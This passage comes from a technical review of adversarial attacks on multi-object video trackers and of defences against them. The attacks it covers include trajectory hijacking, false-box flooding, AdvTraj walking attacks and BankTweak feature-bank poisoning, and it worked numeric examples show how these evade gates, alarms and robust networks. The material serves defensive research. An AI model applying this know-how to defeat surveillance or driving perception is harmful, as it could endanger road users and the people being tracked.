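| MOTR | 58.63 | 42.72 | 42.74–47.72 |
| MOTRv2 | 59.96 | 27.98 | 49.62–54.24 |
| MeMOTR | 67.35 | 29.10 | 55.20–60.65 |
| Samba | 62.91 | 36.30 | 52.10–56.56 |
| CO-MOT | 58.16 | 27.03 | 44.78–52.68 |

Except for MOTR, which again did badly under every attack, the trackers lost 5 to 13 points to attacks computed on other trackers and 27 to 38 points to the strongest attack computed on the tracker itself. An attacker without access to the tracker can therefore do some harm, but much less than one with access.

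Attacks built on one tracker worked better against others with similar designs. MeMOTR and Samba both use long-term memory, and the most harmful transferred attacks on each came from the other. Attacks also transferred fairly well between MOTRv2 and CO-MOT, which Bouzidi and colleagues attribute to similar external detectors. But Yan and colleagues designed CO-MOT to work without an external detector, so a likelier reason is that both trackers are modified versions of MOTR.

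A perturbation prepared in advance would have to work on scenes the attacker hadn't seen, as well as transfer between trackers.

### Do simple image filters help?

A defender can alter each frame slightly before the tracker processes it, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. Bouzidi and colleagues tried random changes of colour and brightness, random noise and a mild blur. The ranges below cover all three filters on MOT17, with one frame attacked.

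| HOTA | No attack | Flooding | Flooding, filtered | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.63 | 45.90 | 47.00–47.18 | 45.89 | 46.00–46.38 |
| MOTRv2 | 59.96 | 39.29 | 52.77–53.19 | 46.76 | 52.61–53.35 |
| MeMOTR | 67.35 | 41.41 | 62.91–63.39 | 41.56 | 57.03–57.13 |
| Samba | 62.91 | 45.53 | 54.95–56.16 | 48.04 | 50.43–50.97 |
| CO-MOT | 58.16 | 37.26 | 52.44–53.42 | 41.73 | 52.61–53.54 |

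The filters brought MeMOTR back to about 63 after flooding, but only to about 57 after memory corruption. MOTR hardly recovered from either attack. Bouzidi and colleagues explain that the false objects used in flooding depend on fine patterns, which a filter easily removes, while memory corruption alters broader features of real people. This explanation fits the results for MeMOTR and Samba, but not those for MOTRv2 and CO-MOT, which returned to about 53 after both attacks.

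Some of the remaining gap may come from the filters themselves. The random noise had a standard deviation of about 25 steps on the 0–255 scale, three times the largest change the attacker could make. The results don't show how the filters affect tracking in clean video.

Bouzidi and colleagues also report no adaptive attack. An attacker could include a filter in the search for a perturbation, much as *PapMOT* trained its printed patch with blur and changes of brightness.

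### Newer trackers

FADE still seems to be the only published attack designed for trackers that carry queries forward, and the design of these trackers has changed since. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TAQ-MOTR*, report a HOTA of 72.0 on DanceTrack. Their tracker uses the memory of existing tracks to form its detect queries, which helps it look for people it isn't yet following. If an attacker corrupted that memory, the error could also affect the search for new people. The detect queries also draw on a second memory that is independent of any track, which might limit the damage.

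Other recent trackers separate detection from association again. MOTIP, for example, first detects everyone in the frame, and then a network predicts each person's identity number. In this design, a damaged track should be less able to stop the detector from finding people, but an attacker could still try to falsify the features the network uses to predict identities.

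## How can overlap matching be defended?

Some defences against false boxes have done well in tests, but those proposed against AdvTraj, an attack in which a walker changes speed abruptly, are mostly untested. The simplest defences only change the tracker's settings. Others need a new motion model, another sensor or a second neural network that checks the tracker's output.

### Settings the tracker already has

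An operator can raise the Kalman filter's noise setting so that the filter gives new detections less weight. As the earlier examples showed, this makes hijacking harder but slows the filter's reaction to real braking and turning.

A higher noise setting also makes AdvTraj easier, because it lowers the filter's gains and so leaves more frames in which two people's ID numbers can be swapped. If a person walking at 30 pixels per frame suddenly stops, the next prediction is off by 30 pixels whatever the setting. With a position gain of 0.8 and a velocity gain of 0.5, the three predictions after that are off by 21, 9 and 2 pixels. With gains of 0.4 and 0.1, they are off by 45, 50 and 47 pixels.

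The reserved age and the hit count affect how long the damage from hijacking lasts more than whether it succeeds. Jia and colleagues found that hijacking took two to three frames on average at every combination they tried. When the reserved age is cut from the recommended 60 frames to five and the hit count from six to two, the false track disappears after 0.17 seconds instead of two, and the real car gets a new track after 0.07 seconds instead of 0.2.

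These shorter times cause more errors even without an attack. Anyone who spends more than five frames behind a pillar comes back with a new ID, and a false detection that lasts two frames becomes a tracked object. A short reserved age also makes it easier for an attacker to delete a track, because hiding the object for five frames is enough.

A higher hit count hinders floods and F&F, the attack that surrounds each person with false boxes, because false boxes must last longer to become tracks. The trackers in the F&F tests waited only one frame. If they had waited six, attacking three frames would probably not have been enough. But a child who runs out between parked cars would then go untracked for 0.2 seconds, and the tracker would take longer to recover a hijacked car.

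A stricter overlap gate rejects badly placed boxes. The standard F&F boxes have an IoU of 0.43 with the true box, so a minimum of 0.5 would exclude them. For boxes 100 pixels wide, that minimum allows a sideways error of 33 pixels, which is ample for pedestrians filmed at 30 frames per second but too little for fast cars filmed at 10. An attacker who knows the minimum can also evade it by using larger false boxes.

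The width of the gate may not matter at all against hijacking. In the simplified filter, with gains a and b, a fake box at distance s from a stationary object puts the next prediction at distance (a + b)·s from the object. If s is the largest shift the gate accepts, the true box falls outside the gate whenever a + b is greater than 1, at any gate width. With gains of 0.8 and 0.5, an overlap limit of 0.3 allows a shift of 54 pixels and puts the prediction 70 pixels away, while a limit of 0.1 allows 82 and puts it 106 away. A wider gate helps only if the attacker can't move the fake box further, for instance because it has to stay close to a printed patch.

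Applying the gate only after finding the best assignment protects a perfectly predicted target from AdvTraj, as shown earlier. However, if the gate rejects a pair, its track and detection stay unmatched, even if another acceptable match was available. This defence still needs testing.

An operator can also set an alarm for sudden jumps in the number of detections. In Shin and colleagues' tests on MOT17, this would have caught the Daedalus flood and F&F, which raised the number of boxes per real person from 0.93 to 3.1. It would have missed hijacking, which left the number unchanged. On the crowded MOT20, Daedalus produced only 1.5 boxes per person, which is harder to distinguish from a normal increase, such as a group of people getting off a bus. An F&F attacker could also target fewer people per frame to avoid the alarm, although the attack would then do less damage.

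### Does opening the gate stop attacks on position?

Shin and colleagues propose widening the Mahalanobis gate. They argue that hijacking and F&F succeed by leaving the true box outside the gate, so a wider gate would let the object rejoin its track. Their measurements at several widths partly support this. As the gate widened, F&F did less damage, and tracking without an attack hardly changed.

They then opened the gate completely and tested three trackers. The table gives the number of points that each attack took off IDF1.

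| Fall in IDF1 with the gate fully open | Hijacking | F&F |
|---|---|---|
| StrongSORT, MOT17 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| MOTDT, MOT17 | 3.11 | 2.09 |
| DeepSORT, MOT17 | 4.41 | 7.75 |
| StrongSORT, MOT20 | 2.93 | 2.68 |
| MOTDT, MOT20 | 3.62 | 4.53 |
| DeepSORT, MOT20 | 12.94 | 19.77 |

The claim that an open gate counters both attacks is fair for StrongSORT on MOT17 but not for DeepSORT on MOT20, where F&F still raised the number of identity switches from 1,821 to 10,990. AssA fell from 76.89 to 56.93, while DetA fell only from 63.66 to 61.05, so almost all of the loss was in identity association.

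If the researchers are right to blame DeepSORT's rule of matching the most recently seen tracks first, dropping that rule might help an operator more than changing the gate.

The loss in ordinary tracking may also have been small partly because each video segment lasted only 30 frames, so hardly any track could be lost for long. In continuous footage, a tracker with an open gate could give someone who enters on the left the ID of a similar-looking person who exited on the right a second earlier. Short segments contain few chances for this error.

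All three trackers also compare appearance, so their results are limited evidence about overlap matching. Once the gate is open, appearance alone decides the first round of matches. A tracker such as SORT doesn't compare appearance. If it accepted boxes with an IoU of zero, it would score all pairs of non-overlapping boxes equally and choose between them arbitrarily.

Opening the gate therefore makes the tracker depend more on appearance, which helps BankTweak. With the gate fully open, BankTweak did more damage than hijacking or F&F in all six combinations. An open gate is a poor defence if an attacker may be able to alter the video. It makes more sense against an attacker who can only control how they walk, because an abrupt stop could no longer push their box outside their own track's gate.

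### Better predictions

Wang and colleagues suggest several defences against AdvTraj, but they tested only one of the motion models they propose, StrongSORT's adaptive filter. They tested it only as part of the complete tracker, so its own contribution remains unknown.

They also suggest the extended Kalman filter and the particle filter, but test neither. An extended Kalman filter replaces the constant-speed rule with a formula that can describe a curved path, and approximates that formula with a straight line at each step. With a formula for steady turning, it can follow a car that turns at a steady rate, but it doesn't predict a sudden stop.

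A particle filter keeps many guesses about an object's state, moves each one differently and gives more weight to those that fit the next detection. Some guesses can include a stop. If a tenth of them do and the rest continue at 30 pixels per frame, the average prediction is 27 pixels ahead. When the object stops, the first prediction is almost as wrong as if every guess had kept moving. Recovery should be faster, because the guesses that stopped fit the new detection best.

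A motion model that predicts ordinary walkers more accurately leaves the attacker less room, even if it doesn't predict the attacker's stop. This is because the error in the target's predicted position limits how much the attacker can gain from the exchange. In the earlier example, halving that error from ten pixels to five cuts the gain from 0.29 to 0.11.

A developer could also tune the filter to the movements that attackers use. Wang and colleagues warn that this may cause more identity switches in normal use, because developers choose the usual settings to suit how most people move.

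A related experiment suggests that the gain may be small. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that slightly shifts the boxes around objects, so that a car mispredicts their paths. Training the path predictor further on attacked examples lowered one measure of the attack's success only from 40% to 35%. In scenes without an attack, the average error at the end of the predicted path rose from 2.18 to 2.22 metres. The experiment tested path prediction, which comes after tracking, so it is only indirect evidence about a tracker's filter.

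### Measuring depth

Two people can overlap in the picture while standing well apart. A second camera or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could reveal the gap. Wang and colleagues propose both methods but do not test them.

The example of the abrupt stop shows why depth should help. Suppose a person's 100-pixel-wide box represents half a metre, and the tracker matches people by distance instead of overlap. If it ignores depth, keeping the identity numbers gives a total distance of 0.20 metres and exchanging them gives 0.10, so it exchanges them. If it uses depth and the attacker is a metre nearer the camera than the target, each wrong match spans at least a metre. Exchanging the numbers then gives a total of about two metres, while keeping them still gives 0.20. To succeed, the attacker would have to almost touch the target.

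Depth should also help against hijacking, since a patch that moves a car's box in the camera image doesn't move the car in the lidar data. But many surveillance systems have one camera per scene and no lidar. Lidar can also be deceived, as it was in the 2024 attack on path prediction, so combining sensors helps most when an attacker can't deceive both at once.

*AD$^2$* (2026) trains a classifier to detect disagreement between cameras with overlapping views and between successive frames. It protects driving systems that use a single network to turn images into driving decisions, so a tracker would need its own version.

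### Checking that a track moves like its object

A defence can also check the tracker's output without changing the tracker. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's movement fits its label. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, classifies the object using the position, height and width of the boxes in its track. If the detector has labelled the object a person but the boxes move like a car's, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It needs only about five frames.

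PercepGuard is mainly meant to detect attacks that change an object's label. On BDD100K driving videos, it detected more than 99% of patches that were not designed to evade it, and raised false alarms for 5% of ordinary objects. At that rate, a busy street scene with 20 objects would cause at least one false alarm 64% of the time if errors were independent. False alarms can occur, for example, when a driver begins to change lanes and then swerves back.

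The detection rate fell when the attacker also tried to evade the check. In response, the researchers added the speed of the camera car and the relative speed of the object to the network's input. For example, a track that keeps pace with a car on a motorway can't belong to a pedestrian, whatever the shape of its boxes.

| Attack designed to evade PercepGuard | Detected from boxes alone, BDD100K | Detected with speeds added, CARLA |
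|---|---|---|
| Patch of 60 × 60 pixels | 85.67% | 99.35% |
| Changes to everything except the sky | 42.35% | 96.91% |

The improvement is large, but the speeds may not explain all of it, because the two columns come from different datasets, one real and one simulated. An attacker can also target the added measurements. With the 60-pixel patch, detection fell to 85.26% when the attacker also falsified readings from the car's own speed sensor, and to 72.74% when the attacker falsified the lidar data as well.

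On real roads, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks made with a monitor or a projector. In the two it missed, the vehicles were moving at about 2 miles per hour, a believable speed for a pedestrian. *Fight Fire with Fire*, a 2023 paper on a rival defence, reported a less favourable result for the same kind of attack, in which cars are misclassified as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score was 0.781 on 147 attacked sequences, where a perfect detector would score 1.

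Hijacking doesn't change a car's label, and a car that drifts sideways still moves like a car. Man and colleagues thought PercepGuard might detect hijacking anyway, because an attacker would find it hard to keep the false movement believable. Largely the same team tested this in their next defence, *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), by moving the boxes of vehicles 200 pixels to imitate a lane change. PercepGuard and two other consistency checks, SCEME and KEMLP, detected none of these attacks.

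Later attacks with small or gradual changes produced similar results. PercepGuard raised an alarm in only 4 of 400 scenes under the lidar attack. Against one version of *FlyTrap*, the umbrella attack, it detected an average of 2.8% of attacks, which is below its original false alarm rate.

### Checking that a box contains a body

VOGUES is designed to detect hijacking. It searches the image for the parts of each object, such as a person's head and limbs or a car's wheels and bumpers, and draws a box around each set of parts. It then tries to pair each of these boxes with one tracked box, requiring an IoU of at least 0.5, and raises an alarm if any box of either kind is left unpaired. For example, if an attacker has moved a pedestrian's tracked box off to the left of their body, it can't be paired with the box around their body parts.

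| Hijacking detected by VOGUES | Pedestrians | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Altered digital images | 99.49% | 100% |
| Real scenes with a projector | 100% of 16 videos | 90.9% of 33 videos |

The digital pedestrian test mainly used still images in which the tracked box was 200 pixels away from its person, so its high score mostly shows that the attack didn't stop VOGUES from finding bodies. The researchers report false alarms in 1.78% of driving samples and 2.98% of surveillance samples. Their overall figure of 3.29% can't be right, because it exceeds both rates. The average weighted by the number of samples is 2.35%.

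These tests used DaSiamRPN, a tracker that follows one chosen object. They didn't cover a problem that arises with multi-object trackers, which keep tracks in memory while their objects are out of sight. A person who walks behind a pillar leaves a track without a visible body, just as hijacking does. If VOGUES checked such tracks, ordinary occlusions would set off alarms. If it ignored them, it would have to detect hijacking from the untracked body alone, but every newcomer also has an untracked body until they reach the hit count.

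A multi-object hijacking attack can also use smaller shifts. For boxes 100 pixels wide, a fake box shifted sideways by up to 33 pixels still meets the 0.5 overlap limit. If the filter weights detections heavily, with a noise setting of 0.1, a single fake box shifted by 33 pixels can put the next prediction 63 pixels from the true box, which an overlap gate of 0.3 then rejects. VOGUES could miss the attacked frame and detect the problem only after the track has left its object.

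VOGUES should easily detect F&F during the attack, because F&F puts four boxes around one body. Afterwards, each person again has one box in the right place, and only the identity number is wrong. BankTweak causes identity errors without ever moving the boxes. VOGUES compares positions and shapes, so it cannot detect either kind of error.

### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who knows about VOGUES has to move the body parts as well as the box. To make this harder, Muller and colleagues trained a second network on how bodies and vehicles normally move, so that it can reject a pose with missing joints or stretched limbs. Evading both checks required image changes 49.9% stronger than those in an ordinary attack, compared with 21.9% without the second network. In the paper's summary, Muller and colleagues claim the changes must be 30 times stronger, but their measurements don't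 support this.

Adaptive attacks on digital images always succeeded when there was no limit on the changes, but the changes were obvious to the eye. In 40 simulated driving videos, the researchers excluded surfaces that a projector can't alter, such as the sky, but still allowed unlimited brightness, and about 85% of the attacks succeeded. In real scenes, their small projector was too weak, and VOGUES detected every adaptive attack that fooled the tracker.

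The protection therefore depends partly on the attacker's budget. The researchers estimate that a projector strong enough for dim surroundings would cost about $13,000, and one strong enough for daylight about $375,000. A defence that only makes an attack more expensive can still be worthwhile, but such estimates quickly go out of date as equipment gets cheaper and attackers find more efficient patterns.

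Other defences need the same kind of test. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) report that PhySense, which also looks for inconsistencies, withstood adaptive attacks, and they tested it on recorded data and in real driving. An adaptive attacker would move the fake box further to get around a wider gate, target fewer people to avoid an alarm that counts boxes, and make the attack last longer to overcome a higher hit count. A defence that stops only the original version of an attack may depend on a setting that the attacker could change.

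### Why real movement can pass every check

These checks have little to detect in an AdvTraj attack, because the camera records real people, the detector labels them correctly, and each box contains a complete body. PercepGuard flags movement that doesn't suit a person, but people do stop suddenly. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could run up behind someone and stop to pick up a dropped wallet. However, they didn't test AdvTraj against PercepGuard or VOGUES.

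In the earlier example, exchanging the numbers makes the tracks smoother overall, so searching their history for sudden jumps would not reveal the exchange. The attacker had been moving 30 pixels per frame and the target 10. With the correct numbers, their next steps are 0 and 20 pixels, so their velocities change by 30 and 10. With the numbers exchanged, the steps are 25 pixels forwards and 5 backwards, and the velocities change by only 5 and 15.

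The tracker chose the false paths because they are smoother than the true ones. A check for jerky movement would therefore make the same mistake, and might flag the true paths as the attack. To find the error, a defence needs evidence that isn't in the bounding boxes, such as depth or the colour of a coat.

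## How can appearance matching be defended?

A defender can harden the re-identification network so that small changes to an image have little effect on its feature. A defender can also protect the banks of past features so that a false feature does less harm once it gets in. Researchers have worked on hardening the network for years, mostly with still photographs, but have paid much less attention to protecting the banks. No published work seems to have tested either kind of defence against BankTweak, the attack that swaps two people's identity numbers by planting false features in their banks.

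### Training on attacked images

The usual way to harden a neural network is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and teaches the network to give the right answer on the altered versions. For a classifier, the right answer is a label. A re-identification network is often trained with a classifier attached, which identifies the person in each training image. The developer then removes the classifier because the people being tracked were not in the training set, and the tracker compares appearances using only the distances between features.

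Training a network against attacks on its labels therefore prepares it poorly for attacks on distances. Bai, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, compared the two attacks on Market-1501, a collection of photographs of 1,501 people. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that is high when a search ranks photographs of the right person ahead of everyone else's. An attack that pushed images across the classifier's boundaries lowered an undefended network's score from 77.5 to 52.9, while one that increased the distances directly lowered it to 0.4. Two pictures of the same person can cross a boundary together and stay close to each other, so crossing it does not necessarily spoil the match.

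Removing the classifier may also remove some of the protection. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, trained an image classifier adversarially, froze the part that computes features and retrained only the classifier on clean images. Accuracy under attack fell from 54.0% to 50.8%. The loss was modest, but training re-identification networks against attacks on distances instead of labels raised mAP from 36.3 to 45.4 under one attack and from 26.2 to 28.4 under another.

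Training on distances can fail in a way that training on labels does not. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, work with triplets: an image A, another image P of the same object and an image N of a different one. They define a triplet's hardness and the training loss as

H = d(A, P) − d(A, N)

loss = max(0, H + 0.2).

The attacker alters the images to raise the hardness, H. If the attacker can raise H to 0.5 every time, the loss is 0.7. A network that gives every image the same feature has H = 0 and a loss of only 0.2, whatever the attacker does, so training may produce this useless network. Zhou and Patel avoid this by stopping each attack when H reaches a chosen value, which starts near −0.2 and rises towards 0 as the network improves.

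Fixing the hardness at 0 from the start made the network collapse. Any two images had a cosine similarity of 1.000, and only 0.8% of searches returned a correct first result. Its robustness score was still 29.7, about the same as the 29.6 of a working network, so a robustness score means little without the accuracy on clean images.

### What robustness costs

The table shows results on Market-1501 for an attack that changed pixels by up to 8 steps out of 255. Rank-1 is the percentage of searches whose first result is the right person.

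| Defence | mAP, clean | Rank-1, clean | mAP, attacked | Rank-1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 92.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Two image filters combined | 77.2 | 90.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Bai and colleagues' defence | 76.9 | 91.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Earlier adversarial training | 69.7 | 88.2 | 8.6 | 18.1 |
| Training with varying attack strength | 69.8 | 88.4 | 12.7 | 24.9 |
| Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, basic version | 67.2 | 88.0 | 28.4 | 52.3 |
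| Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, full version | 68.5 | 88.2 | 32.0 | 55.2 |

The original paper reported a much better result than the one in the third row. Bai and colleagues attacked their training images once, added the altered copies to the training set and trained a new network. mAP rose from 0.4 to 74.1 on attacked test images and fell by less than one point on clean ones. But they had prepared the attacked test images against the old network. When an attacker computes the changes using the new network, the defence does almost nothing. The later methods attack the network repeatedly during training, which protects it better but lowers its score on clean images more.

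The full version of the newest defence adds synthetic photographs of people who appear rarely in the training set and makes other changes to the training. Together, these changes add 3.6 points under attack. The basic version was already 15.7 points ahead of the best earlier defence, so most of the lead must come from something other than these changes, perhaps the training settings. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues also report the best of three runs.

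On clean images, the full version lowers mAP by 10 points but Rank-1 by only 3.8. On DukeMTMC, another set of pedestrian photographs, the drops are 13.5 and 8.0 points. The protection also transfers poorly to new surroundings. A network trained on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC scored 19.1 mAP on clean images and 6.2 under attack. An operator who installs a ready-made network on a new camera may get similarly weak protection.

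A more recent approach starts from a network that already works and limits how far training can change it. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, add a penalty,

|f_new(x + δ) − f_old(x)|²,

which keeps the new network's feature for an attacked image close to the old network's feature for the clean one. Their networks recognise places, not people. With pixel changes of up to 4 steps, the limit BankTweak used, the share of correct first results rose from zero to 23% for one network and 26% for another, averaged over four test sets. The average cost on clean images was 12 to 14 points, but it ranged from under 2 points on city streets to 24 on scenes unlike the training data.

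This penalty might also help trackers by keeping features near their old positions. Trackers reject matches above a fixed cosine distance, and retraining the network may change the scale of those distances. The penalty should make the existing limit more usable, but this is an inference that nobody appears to have tested.

### Could a robust network stop BankTweak?

BankTweak's imitations must come within a cosine distance of 0.2 of another person's feature, and its decoys must be farther than that from both people's features. Zhou and Patel measured how well an attacker could do both on CUB, a set of bird photographs, with pixel changes of up to 8 steps. Some of their results are ordinary distances between features of length one, where a distance of D corresponds to a cosine distance of D²/2.

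| Birds, average under attack | Undefended | Robust training | Robust training with an extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first result, clean images | 53.9% | 36.5% | 34.9% |
| Imitation: cosine distance from the image imitated | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Decoy: cosine distance from the image's own clean feature | 1.55 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Both kinds of false feature, imitations and decoys, meet BankTweak's requirements against the undefended network. Robust training makes imitations fail but still allows decoys. The extra term, which keeps an altered image closer to its original than to other pictures of the same kind, stops decoys too. But it also makes unrelated clean images look more alike, so the limit of 0.2 might no longer separate them.

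These averages suggest that a robust network could interrupt BankTweak. They don't prove it, because they were measured on birds rather than pedestrians, and an attacker can choose two people who already look similar. BankTweak's smaller pixel changes should make defence easier.

### Comparing several networks

A defender can also look for signs of manipulated features without changing the network. *Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that searches a gallery of stored photographs with several networks and examines the 15 best results from each. For a normal picture, the results resemble the picture and one another, and the networks return many of the same photographs. An attacked picture tends to return a mixture of unrelated people. A small classifier learns to tell the two patterns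 apart.

Using four networks, the detector classified 98.5% of images correctly on Market-1501 and 95.3% on DukeMTMC, in tests where half the images were attacked. Using only the attacked network, it still reached 95.2% on Market-1501. When trained on one attack and tested on others, the detector was between 93.7% and 96.9% accurate.

In tests where the attacker knew about the detector and added its checks to the attack, accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points. In a harder test, the attacker tried to make every network return the same wrong person. This worked for only 211 of 3,368 pictures, and the detector caught 88.6% of those, so about 24 attacks (0.7% of attempts) succeeded undetected.

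A tracker would have to make this check far more often than a search system. With 20 people in view at 30 frames per second, it would check 600 features a second. If 1.5% of clean features caused an alarm, there would be nine false alarms a second. A usable version would have to wait for several alarms about the same person, but BankTweak needs only five frames. Running four networks on every box would also slow the tracker down.

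Different networks also share weaknesses. In Bai and colleagues' tests, images altered to fool one network lowered mAP from 78.2 to 25.1 on a second network and from 75.3 to 43.5 on a third. Disagreement between networks therefore reveals precise imitations, which rarely fool several networks at once, more reliably than decoys that only have to look unfamiliar.

### From photographs to a tracker

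The detector of Wang, Li and colleagues relies on a gallery that the attacker cannot alter. They consider this reasonable because galleries are large and usually secured. A tracker's feature bank is small, and an attacker can alter it because each match adds a feature. By the fourth frame of BankTweak, Ben's bank contains genuine-looking features that match the decoy Anna imitates. A second network with its own bank might still detect that Anna's image resembles Anna, but nobody seems to have tried this.

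Other differences make the tracker's task easier. On Market-1501, a network must find a person among nearly 20,000 pictures from several cameras. A tracker chooses among the few dozen people in view, whom the same camera filmed a moment ago. A 10-point loss in mAP might therefore lower the tracker's IDF1 by much less than 10 points. IDF1 would probably still fall somewhat, since a better appearance network raised it when Du and colleagues developed StrongSORT.

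None of these methods would help against AdvTraj, because it leaves the images unaltered. A hardened network could make that attack easier if it distinguishes people less well.

Existing defences for trackers focus on parts of the system other than appearance matching. Wang and colleagues argue that protecting the detector also weakens attacks that depend on fooling it, but BankTweak leaves the detected boxes where they are. TrackShield, which Gu and colleagues built to defend against attacks that slow trackers down, monitors quantities such as the number of tracks and unmatched detections. BankTweak hardly changes the number of objects, so TrackShield would probably miss it.

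### Keeping every feature or keeping an average

DeepSORT goes by the closest of its 100 stored features, while StrongSORT, FairMOT and Deep OC-SORT each keep a running average.

StrongSORT and FairMOT give the past a weight of 0.9 when they average a track's features, so after five poisoned frames the old average still makes up 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the new one. If the false feature is the same in all five frames and at right angles to the person's real one, the new average is at a cosine distance of 0.18 from the real feature and 0.43 from the false one. With a limit of 0.2, the track still matches the original person but not someone with the false appearance. In DeepSORT's bank, 95 of the 100 features are still genuine, but a detection with the false appearance matches one of the other five almost perfectly.

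The average also recovers sooner. If the track stays on the right person, the false share falls from 41% to 5% after 20 clean frames, whereas DeepSORT's bank takes 100 matches to clear. Giving the past more weight increases protection but makes the tracker slower to learn a real change of appearance.

| Weight on the past | Old average left after five poisoned frames | Frames until a new appearance makes up half the average |
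|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 69 |

The best evidence from a tracker comes from the F&F attack, which succeeded far more often against FairMOT when the tracker gave less weight to past appearance. The evidence from BankTweak is less clear. The attack also harmed StrongSORT's tracking, but Shin and colleagues may have tested a version that keeps a bank of past appearance features.

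A patient attacker can also move an average gradually. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied this problem in systems that flag unusual network traffic. Such a system keeps the centre c of past data, accepts a new point x if it lies within a radius r, and then updates the centre:

c′ = c + (x − c)/n.

With n fixed at 10, this is the trackers' average with a weight of 0.9. An attacker who always sends a point at the edge of the accepted region moves the centre by r/10 each time, so moving it three radii takes 30 points. If n instead grows with every point, each new point moves the centre less. Starting from n = 10, moving it three radii takes about 200 points, and six radii about 4,200. But a system that gives all past points equal weight can hardly adapt to real changes.

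In a tracker, a cosine distance limit of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, and a feature at that limit turns the track's average feature by 3.5 degrees. An attacker who could produce any feature would need 16 frames, about half a second, to bring the average close enough to match a stranger whose feature was initially at right angles to it. This estimate is inferred from the formula and has not been tested.

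Kloft and Laskov also show that limiting the attacker's share of the data can cap the damage, because genuine data pull the centre back. That might help against a printed pattern that works only in some frames, but BankTweak's attacker controls every frame.

DeepSORT could keep its bank but require more than one close entry, for instance by using the third-smallest distance instead of the smallest. When BankTweak triggers the exchange, Ben's bank contains only two copies of the decoy that Anna imitates, so she would no longer match his track. This idea is also untested, and an attacker who knew about it could repeat each false feature for more frames.

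### Refusing to store a doubtful feature

A tracker could also block the route BankTweak uses to get features into the bank. It could still match an unfamiliar-looking person by overlap, but store the person's feature only if it lies within the usual distance limit of one already in the bank. Nobody appears to have tested this rule either, but tracing BankTweak's steps gives an idea of what would happen.

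In the first frame, both people keep their numbers by overlap, and the tracker discards the decoys. In the second, Anna resembles Ben, while Ben repeats a decoy that is no longer in his bank. Nothing competes with Anna for Ben's track, so with the position gate open she takes his number at once. However, her false feature only adds another likeness of Ben to his bank. When the real images return, each person should match their own track again, so the rule would make the exchange brief rather than lasting.

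An attacker who knows the rule can approach the target appearance in steps. If the tracker compares each new feature with the closest entry in its bank, every accepted feature becomes a starting point for the next. Each step can cover 37 degrees, so two intermediate features are enough to connect two people whose features are at right angles. With a running average, the same approach takes the 16 frames calculated above, so the rule should work much better with an average than with DeepSORT's bank.

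The rule would also cause problems when a person's appearance really does change suddenly. Someone who turns round slowly gives the tracker many views, each similar enough to the last to be stored. But someone who steps from shade into bright sunlight, or opens an umbrella, may look unfamiliar from one frame to the next. Overlap matching would preserve that person's number while they stayed in view, but the tracker would never add the new appearance to the bank. If they then passed behind a bus, they would probably come out with a new number.

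A compromise is to hold unfamiliar features in a waiting list and admit them once the person has looked the same for, say, 30 frames (one second). BankTweak changes Anna's appearance from frame to frame, so none of her false features would qualify. An adaptive attacker would have to hold each false feature for the full 30 frames, which would lengthen the attack and give other checks more time to detect it. The tracker would still use overlap to assign features to each person's waiting list, and in a dense crowd it could add a neighbour's.
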